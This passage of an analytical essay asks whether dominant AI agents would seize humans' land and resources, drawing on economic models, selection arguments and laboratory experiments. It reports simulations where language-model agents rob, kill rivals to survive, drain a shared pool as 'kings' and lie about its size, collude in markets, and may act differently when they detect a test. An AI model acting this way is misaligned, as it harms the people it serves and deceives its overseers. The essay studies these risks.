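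A critic answered that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if they could trade with mosquitoes. Barnett replied that eradication would be very difficult and would damage the environment, while blood from cattle or pigs would be easy to supply. Better technology might make eradication cheaper, but he sees no reason it wouldn't also make storing blood cheaper.

He is right that the comparison stays the same if both costs fall at the same rate. But blood is a yearly expense and eradication is a one-time expense, so a patient party might still prefer eradication, as a patient group might fight once to avoid paying rent forever.

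The critic also said that the analogy fails because people take up space and energy that an AI could use for more chips. Barnett answered that he meant only to refute the idea that a much stronger party always does best by wiping out a weaker one. The example does refute that idea, but both he and the critic imagine somebody deciding what to do about mosquitoes. A developer who drains a marsh to build houses may kill thousands of mosquitoes without considering whether killing them is worthwhile.

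### Threats, charges and concern

A threat of punishment can deter agents considering a seizure, but it doesn't prevent damage that they haven't noticed or don't connect with their own actions. Something else has to make them take that damage into account.

Suppose a factory earns a group 100 and does 30 worth of damage to nearby farms, and building it in a desert would cost an extra 20. If the group pays nothing for the damage, it builds next to the farms. If a tax or a court makes it pay the 30, it chooses the desert. If the desert would cost an extra 50 instead, it builds next to the farms and pays for the damage, and the farmers are no worse off provided the money reaches them. Liability also gives the group a reason to look for possible damage before it builds.

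Concern for the farmers could have a similar effect without a court. But a group that cared about their losses a tenth as much as its own would spend only 3 to prevent the damage, and would still build next to the farms. People's treatment of nature shows how little weak concern can achieve. Governments have pledged to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030 and plan to spend $200 billion on the effort. But in 2023, $7.3 trillion of public and private money went to activities that harm nature, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *Biodiversity loss a risk to global economy, IPBES report says*.

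Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* treats pollution as a kind of theft, because a polluter reduces the value of what other people use without paying them. The comparison holds if the polluter knows about the damage and if the victims can trace it and impose a penalty. The polluter then weighs its gain against the penalty, as a thief would.

He extends the comparison to an AI that rules and taxes people, and argues that a patient one will keep pollution to a sustainable level. This argument also holds up to a point. If the AI takes half of what people produce and its smoke would reduce their output by 30, it loses 15 and will spend up to 15 on cleaner chimneys. An AI that takes nothing from people has no such loss to avoid, so people would have some protection if the AI taxed them that they would lack if it ignored them.

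The comparison also fails for the defences people might use. Villagers can discourage a thief by keeping few goods on hand, but that won't protect their fields from smoke.

People couldn't make dominant AI agents pay for the damage they did. The agents might charge one another for heat and pollution that damaged their machines, but they would have no reason to keep either low enough for crops to grow unless some of them cared whether people ate.

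## Would competition push AI agents to claim what people hold?

Even if most AI agents care whether people eat and leave them enough land and energy to live on, people could still be in danger from the few agents that take whatever they can. The argument is that those few would have more to invest, so they would grow faster than the rest and might in time hold nearly everything.

Dan Hendrycks (2023) makes this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starting from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ from one another, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction, so web browsers can meet them. Internet Explorer lost its users to rivals such as Google Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology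 as Chrome. AI agents would meet the conditions if companies adapted agents to different jobs, built new versions from old ones and copied whichever worked best.

In Hendrycks's story, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs only not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options. It may seldom break the law, but it does better whenever doing so would help and nobody would notice, so more companies adopt agents like it. This can happen without anyone, including the agents, wanting to harm people. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whatever it intends. Selection could therefore lead agents to displace people as well as expropriate them.

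### How fast would claimants take over?

Call agents that take people's resources claimants, and agents that leave people alone sparers. If sparing people lowers an agent's growth by c a year, then after t years

claimants / sparers = starting ratio × e^(ct)

The ratio doubles every 0.69/c years. If c is one percentage point, doubling takes about 69 years, and claimants that started with 1% of all the agents' resources would hold half of them after about 460 years. If c is a tenth of a point, doubling takes about 693 years, and the same claimants would reach half after about 4,600.

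The size of c depends on how much the sparers set aside. Suppose agents' resources grow each year by 10% of the part they use.

| Share of resources set aside for people | Growth lost per year | Time for the ratio to double |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 14 years |
| 10% | 1 point | 69 years |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 693 years |
| 4.5 × 10^-10 | 4.5 × 10^-9 points | 15 billion years |

The last row is for agents that have surrounded the Sun and give up only the light that reaches Earth. The fifteen billion years in that row is longer than the universe has existed. Competition therefore works strongly against sparers while Earth is most of what agents can reach, but hardly at all once they can reach much more.

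Even the top row overstates the sparers' disadvantage, because the share that people need shrinks as the agents grow. Seizing Earth gives claimants a head start, but that lead doesn't keep compounding. Sparers that leave people half of everything at the start never fall behind by more than a factor of two, which is a delay of seven years at 10% growth.

The advantage compounds only if sparing people slows growth by a similar proportion at every stage. Rules of conduct might do that, because an agent that checks each new project for harm to people loses time on every project, however large the agent becomes. Hendrycks's law-abiding agent has this handicap. His argument therefore gives a stronger reason to expect agents to lose their scruples than to expect agents that spare people to fall behind because they left Earth alone.

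Faster growth would speed up selection, but each doubling in size would still change the ratio of claimants to sparers by the same factor. Suppose scruples reduce an agent's growth rate by a tenth, whatever that rate is. Claimants would then double ten times in the time sparers take to double nine times. Over the 38 or so doublings between today's energy use and 1% of the Sun's output, claimants would gain on sparers by a factor of about 14, which would raise their share of the agents' resources from 1% to 12%. If scruples halved the growth rate, claimants would end up with more than 99.9%.

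### Racing for the stars

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that exponential growth can't last in space because every settler takes up room. If agents settle a sphere whose radius grows at a steady speed, its volume grows by about 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a millennium. Settlers who travel 1% more slowly fill a sphere only about 3% smaller if nobody gets in their way. But if faster rivals set out from the same place, those rivals reach every new star first.

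*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models such a race. Colonists send probes from star to star, and whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony can launch 1,000 probes if it waits a century, and that one probe in 500 survives the journey, so the colony founds two more. A colony that launches only 500 probes but does so earlier founds just one, but its descendants reach new stars sooner, so colonies that waited find the stars ahead of them occupied.

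This continues until each colony at the frontier founds only one other on average, having given up its whole surplus for speed. If colonies are a distance x apart and T years pass between generations, the winners are those that maximise

x / T, subject to N / A ≥ 1

where N is the number of probes a colony launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Earth might be spared in the same way if the colonists had no quick use for it. But in two versions of the model, colonists with the winning preferences don't leave their home system until growth there has slowed. If that is right, they would have strong reason to use Earth before they left.

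The model needs colonists with different values who are free to act on them, no enforceable property rights in unclaimed systems, and a great many generations. *Space races* questions whether there would be so many, since probes that travel very long distances in a single trip would pass through only a few generations. Wei Dai raised another doubt in a 1998 email exchange, suggesting that only the borders between competing regions would be under pressure, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said it would take a model to be sure.

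In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes races that everyone would like to stop from races that some agents enjoy. An agent that wants paperclips doesn't want to burn a galaxy just to reach the next one 1% faster, so it would gladly agree with its rivals to slow down. He calls agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake "locusts". Locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement, so the other agents would have to stop them from arising or growing too powerful. He adds that agents with good values may have to protect fragile human bodies, which locusts wouldn't need to do.

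How much locusts could take depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. A commenter on the talk gave defenders about an 80% chance of having it, and therefore estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people feel confident about space warfare at all.

### Making seizures unprofitable

If other agents punish seizures, claimants may not grow faster after all. Suppose the others catch a fraction q of the claimants each year and confiscate a share k of what those claimants own. Claimants as a group then lose their advantage when

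q × k ≥ c

Suppose seizing people's resources adds one percentage point to an AI agent's annual growth. If the penalty is losing all its wealth, other agents can cancel that advantage by catching 1% of the offenders each year. If the penalty is a tenth of its wealth, they have to catch 10% a year. When people hold only a tiny share of all resources, seizing that share adds little to growth, so even very lax enforcement would be enough.

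A majority can also stop a minority from doing something bad without having to outgrow it, as Christiano points out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Hendrycks proposes that AIs form a "Leviathan", a coalition that bands together against any member trying to dominate the others. Like law on Grace's account, it works only if no agent is stronger than all the rest combined. Hendrycks thinks it would be catastrophic for people if the members colluded against them.

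Competition can also weaken enforcement. If policing lowers an agent's annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, agents that spare people but leave the policing to others will slowly outgrow those that police. The coalition therefore has to make all its members contribute, and its rules have to protect people's property as well as the agents' own.

Property law is also harder to enforce over long distances. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants ravage their surroundings or live sustainably depends on how strongly they coordinate. His frontier has no property law because the colonists travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If one agent robs another ten light years from the nearest enforcer, the news takes ten years to arrive and help takes at least ten more. On Earth, a message can reach anyone in a fraction of a second,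 so enforcement would be easiest where people live.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of control over competition, but this worries him. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they couldn't overthrow him. Agents that could stop any rival from growing could also keep people from ever regaining power.

### Taking first and sharing later

Agents that understand how competition selects among them could copy the methods of agents that claim what people hold, and decide later what to do with what they gain. Christiano considers a world in which people control 99% of resources and an AI with other goals controls 1%. If people split into 99 equal groups and each group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence, people should still end up with 99%. He thinks this is a good first approximation, and lists eleven ways it could fail.

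People might spend much of their wealth on living well while the AI invests everything. If people devote only a tenth of their resources to long-term influence, the AI's share of that influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano expects this to be a one-time loss, which the majority might recover by taxing savers.

The strategy preserves an agent's values better than it preserves the people the agent cares about. An agent that copied the claimants completely would also take the land people live on, and people could starve before it shared what it had taken. It could keep people in cold storage and revive them afterwards. Christiano considers this workable, but he expects that most people would hate it and that it almost certainly won't be necessary. An AI that cares only about paperclips could also threaten to release an engineered plague, and an agent that cares about people would have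 to take the threat seriously.

Sparers could instead copy everything except the seizure and accept a delay of about seven years, but claimants might attack while they are ahead. In the contest formula that Hirshleifer and others use, a side with twice the arms wins 67% of the time if the decisiveness of conflict is 1, but 97% of the time if it is 5. The delay is safe for sparers only if a two-to-one lead isn't enough to conquer them.

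Their goals also have to stay the same until it's time to share. Computers can copy data almost perfectly and correct the errors, so random mutation shouldn't be much of a problem. Deliberate redesign is a bigger problem, because agents in a race have reason to change their successors in whatever way makes them faster. Carlsmith notes that agents that don't mind such changes save the resources others spend preventing them.

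### Choosing which agents to copy

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply to Hendrycks that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to show that AIs will become selfish. Farm animals also meet these conditions, but breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose docile ones. The more designers direct the process, the less it resembles blind natural selection, even in a ruthless market. Commercial aviation offers some support, since Hendrycks himself reports that deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95% in twenty years in a competitive but heavily regulated industry.

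Breeding requires people to control the copying, recognise the traits they want, and be free to choose them. Hendrycks gives reasons to doubt that people can recognise the right traits or will be free to choose them. People will also buy AIs that only seem useful, and leaders who expect to lose a war unless they give their AIs more autonomy might accept a 10% chance of losing control of them. He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights could limit people's influence over which AIs spread. This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to grant some rights early for the sake of peace.

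Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that advanced AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision. Researchers disagree about how close that is. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that ecosystem scenarios are further off than the three researchers suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions when the damage might be irreversible. Rana and Singh add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators can't use the breeder/ecosystem distinction until they can measure when an AI system has become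 able to evolve.

A dominant group of AI agents would control its own copying, so people could no longer choose which agents were copied. The group could choose its successors with as much foresight as people had, but it would choose ones that suited its own goals. This would help people only if the agents in charge when the group became dominant were willing to leave people what they hold, and then refused to create agents that would claim it.

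### When rivals compete for people

Economists usually expect competition to benefit whoever the rivals are competing for. Someone in Carlsmith's audience made this point, saying that sellers in markets do well by giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to what people want in proportion to their money and power. So rival agents would try to please human customers as long as they had something to spend and the agents respected their property.

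Thompson applies the same idea to rulers in a model where people can flee to another AI's territory. Suppose a person's work is worth 30 a year to a group of agents, and the land and energy the person uses would otherwise earn the group 20. The group gains 10 by taking the person in. Rival groups will compete for that 10 by offering better terms, and a group that drives people away will grow more slowly than one that attracts them.

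If machines could earn 45 from the same land and energy, a group would lose 15 a year on each person. Groups that turned people away would then grow faster, and the rivalry between groups that had protected people would now harm them. Hendrycks, who notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, expects this to happen because cooperation based on returning favours lasts only while each side has something to offer.

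People could still survive if just one group was willing to take them in at a loss. If supporting them used a millionth of the group's resources and its rivals grew by 10% a year, the rivals would need about seven million years to double in size relative to the group. But the group would have to be able to defend itself, and people would need a way to reach it. Rivals could block their move by closing borders or agreeing not to compete for people.

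| | Groups gain by hosting people | Groups lose by hosting people |
|---|---|---|
| People can leave | Rivals offer better terms to attract them | People need a group that will accept the loss |
| People can't leave | The local group can take most of what they produce | The local group gains by taking their land |

The right-hand column is more likely once machines can do people's work more cheaply. People would be in most danger when agents no longer needed their work but still depended mainly on Earth. A group that used as much energy as today's world economy would have to double its supply about 13 times to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If its supply doubled every year, then for about 13 years Earth's sunlight would offer the group more energy than it already had.

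## What do people and AI agents do in experiments where they can trade or steal?

Models of conquest assume that each side does whatever benefits it most. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories by letting people earn real money either by producing goods or by taking what others have produced. Researchers now run similar tests on AI agents built from language models, which are trained to predict human-written text.

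### People who can produce or fight

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested Hirshleifer's model of conflict on 279 people in 24 experiments. Over many rounds, each person divided resources between production and fighting. The group would have earned more in total if everyone had fought less, but a selfish player gains by fighting more than that.

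The results were much closer to the selfish prediction than to full cooperation. People cooperated a little more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed every round, and a little more in the sixteenth round than on average. Durham and colleagues think the participants were learning to cooperate. In a later chapter with the same co-authors, Hirshleifer again defends the paradox of power, the tendency of the poorer side to improve its position relative to the richer side.

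Repeated play had a larger effect in a version by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, where some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after fighting a lot at first. When people met only once, fighting could also decline if losers were able to destroy their goods before the winner took them. That would help people defend a harvest or a factory, but not sunlight, which they can't destroy.

Unequal power can make a settlement harder to reach. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) had people bargain under the threat of a fight. When the two sides chose their own demands, they fought more often if one was much stronger. When a mediator proposed the terms, the balance of power didn't affect how often they fought. In Fearon's model, a deal that both sides prefer to fighting exists however unequal they are, so the two sides probably had trouble finding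 it.

### Theft without police

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, studied people who could specialise and trade, but could also steal from one another at no cost. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a demonstration version of the experiment. Students had virtual houses full of goods that earned them income, and had to discover for themselves that they could trade or steal these goods. They argued about it in a chat room, where some scolded the others into playing fair.

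In some groups, people came to respect property without any enforcement. This happened when people organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and then kept their word. Giving people private means of protection made the results worse on average.

In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson found that groups whose property rights had previously gone unenforced were later worse at developing specialisation and long-distance trade.

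*Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest numbers, from an experiment with 580 students in five countries. The students played in groups of five for 24 rounds. In each round, each player divided ten tokens among production, theft and two kinds of protection. A token spent on theft took 10 units of wealth from an unprotected victim.

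If everyone only produced, each player earned 70 a round. One player in such a group could earn 109 by putting three tokens into production and seven into theft. If everyone did this, each earned only 39, which is the outcome economists would predict for purely selfish players.

Without communication, players put an average of 4.8 tokens into production, and none of the 37 groups averaged as many as eight. Other groups could chat by text before the first round and five more times during the game. They put in an average of 8.1 tokens and stole less than half as much, and 25 of the 40 groups averaged at least eight. Chat worked almost as well when players couldn't easily see who had stolen. Groups that talked more about punishing thieves did no better than groups that talked about it less.

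This gives some support to Grace's argument about ants, that talking makes trade possible. But any of the five players could rob any other, so each had something to gain from a general truce. Cooperation also declined in the last four rounds, when the players had little future cooperation left to protect. A dominant group might reach a similar point once it no longer needed anything people produced.

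In another experiment, people's resources ran short at different times, which gave them a different reason to avoid conflict. *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018) found that many people first tried to take from others, then moved to giving and receiving in turn, although the instructions never suggested it. A group that was never short would have less to gain from this kind of exchange.

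Bar-Gill and Engel (2016) found in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* that removing property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency. But an efficient outcome can leave the weaker party with very little, as in the jungle model.

### When one person can take everything

An experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker comes closer to the position of a dominant group. Borah (2026) later adapted it for AI agents in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. The original experiment involved 280 people in 70 groups of four. In one version, a group shared a pool of $120. Three "peasants" could each withdraw up to $30, and then a "king" could take any or all of the remaining money, which was always at least $30.

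The king received a third of whatever he withdrew and a quarter of whatever was left. Withdrawing $3 therefore earned him $1 but reduced his share of the remainder by 75 cents, for a net gain of 25 cents. A purely selfish king would have taken everything, even though each $3 he withdrew cost the three peasants a total of $2.25.

In 19 groups, the kings took $18.16 on average. In another 19, the payoffs were equivalent, but each person started with their own money and decided how much to put into a shared fund. The kings in those groups took only 63 cents on average. People may have been more reluctant to take what had recently belonged to someone else. But restraint reduced a king's earnings very little, and each group played only once.

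### AI agents that can farm, trade or rob

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) placed nine agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in a simulated world with food and land. Each day an agent could farm, propose a trade, rob someone or give something away. The victim of a robbery could fight back or submit permanently to the robber, who was then supposed to protect it from others. In the typical run, all the agents eventually submitted to a single ruler.

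Dai and colleagues compared behaviour before and after this point across 85 runs.

| Share of all actions | Before one agent ruled | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39% | 4% |
| Proposing a trade | 13% | 23% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |

Agents accepted only about a third of the trades that others proposed, both before and after they submitted to one ruler. They never gave anything away. Agents that could remember only one day took over 90 days on average to submit, compared with 21 days in a run with the normal memory of 30 events.

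The high rate of robbery at the start is weak evidence of how the model would behave without prompting, because agents were told that they were self-centred and free of ethical restraints, and that they had to rob others if they ran short of food. The later peace also depended heavily on the rules. Robbing a subordinate brought no prestige, and the ruler had only one action a day, so it could rob at most one of its eight subjects each day, whereas a dominant group could rob everyone at once.

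Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where moving used energy and running out meant death. They did not instruct the agents to survive or to be selfish. The agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. When energy was plentiful, agents often shared it, and only some models attacked.

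In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to be found. Killing the other could therefore keep an agent alive for about 20 more steps if it stayed still. The test covered eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Attacks after adding one sentence about a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
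| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these figures are multiples of one-sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

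The added sentence told the agent, "You are a player in a simulation game." Masumori and Ikegami think the drop in GPT-4o's attacks suggests that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop could equally mean that the model was continuing a different kind of story under each prompt. The sentence changed neither the rules nor the amount of energy, so an agent that simply wanted to survive should have behaved the same way with or without it.

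In a more recent simulation, small models seldom harmed one another even when told to compete. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) used five models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Agents used up energy with every word they produced and gained energy by answering exam questions. Each version of the experiment had five runs of up to 30 rounds.

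Some agents had the goal of maximising their own energy, and others the group's. Agents with the group goal gave energy to revive others that had run out, and sometimes shut down as a result. When Hansen and colleagues added an easy way to sabotage others, agents rarely used it, but in the competitive version some gave others self-serving advice. An agent's stated goal therefore made a large difference, at least for these small models.

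### AI kings

Borah turned the experiment with kings into a game of 12 rounds and tested eleven models. Each model played each version of the game five times, and all four players in a run used the same model. Whatever was left in the pool doubled after each round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapsed permanently if less than $12 remained. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Runs in which the pool lasted, with equal players | Runs in which it lasted, with a king | Average share of the remaining pool the king took each round |
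|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 30% |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 96% |
| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 90% |

Adding a king, who moved last and could take everything, reduced the pool's survival rate (the share of runs in which it lasted) by an average of 73% across all eleven models. Adding a "boss", who also moved last but could take no more than $30, reduced it by 35%. So the power to take everything did more damage than moving last. But the pools of GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash lasted in every run with a king.

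In another version, the king could also lie to the peasants about how much was in the pool. Across the six models in the table, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and even GPT-4o's pool lasted in only three of five runs.

These kings would have earned much more by leaving enough in the pool for it to recover, as Olson's stationary bandit and other calculating expropriators in economic theory would. With GPT-4o mini, all four players together earned about $42 in the game with a king, while an average player in the equal game earned $258. With the other three models whose pools never lasted under a king, the whole group also earned less than one average player did among equals.

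The models seemed to understand this. When Borah asked six of them to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that earned more over several rounds, they chose correctly at least 92% of the time. Evidently, they could recognize that restraint was worthwhile and still fail to show it. In the runs where the pool lasted, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little early and a large share in the final round, much as people became less cooperative near the end of the property experiment.

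The words "king" and "peasant" might have prompted the models to act out a familiar story. To check this, Borah tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with neutral labels instead, and the results barely changed.

### Would a dominant group behave like this?

In Borah's game, the king is more powerful than the peasants, but none of them produce anything because the pool refills by itself. The king therefore can't trade with the peasants, replace them with something more productive or take land from them. The game tests whether an agent that can take everything leaves something for later, which is only part of what people would need from a dominant group.

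*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes the same limitation in economic simulations more generally. Researchers have found that AI agents competing for profit can divide up a market without an explicit agreement, and that stopping this collusion takes strict enforcement. This suggests that agents can coordinate in ways that harm others, but many of these studies have just two agents and fixed rules, and sharing a market is much easier than organising a seizure.

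Most of the simulations contain only AI agents, so they can't show whether agents would treat people differently. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) examines this more directly by testing whether agents favour their own group and whether this changes when they are told that the others are human. It reports that the agents are biased, and that the bias depends on what they believe about the others. This is relevant to Grace's worry about a clear line between people and AIs, though favouring one's own group is much less serious than robbing another.

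Few findings held across all the models. Some attacked when starving, while others shared or did neither, so language models have no general tendency to steal. The most consistent result is that cooperation usually broke down when one agent had unlimited power over a shared resource. None of these simulations used the strongest models available in late 2026, which might be more restrained or better at calculating when to steal.

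Language models have also been trained on many stories about starving rivals and greedy kings, and they lose nothing real when an imaginary agent dies. A model that recognises a test may behave the way the experimenter seems to want. People in laboratories also know they are in an experiment, but they keep the money they earn, so their behaviour is better evidence about the effects of real incentives. But they may dislike stealing for reasons that an AI doesn't share.
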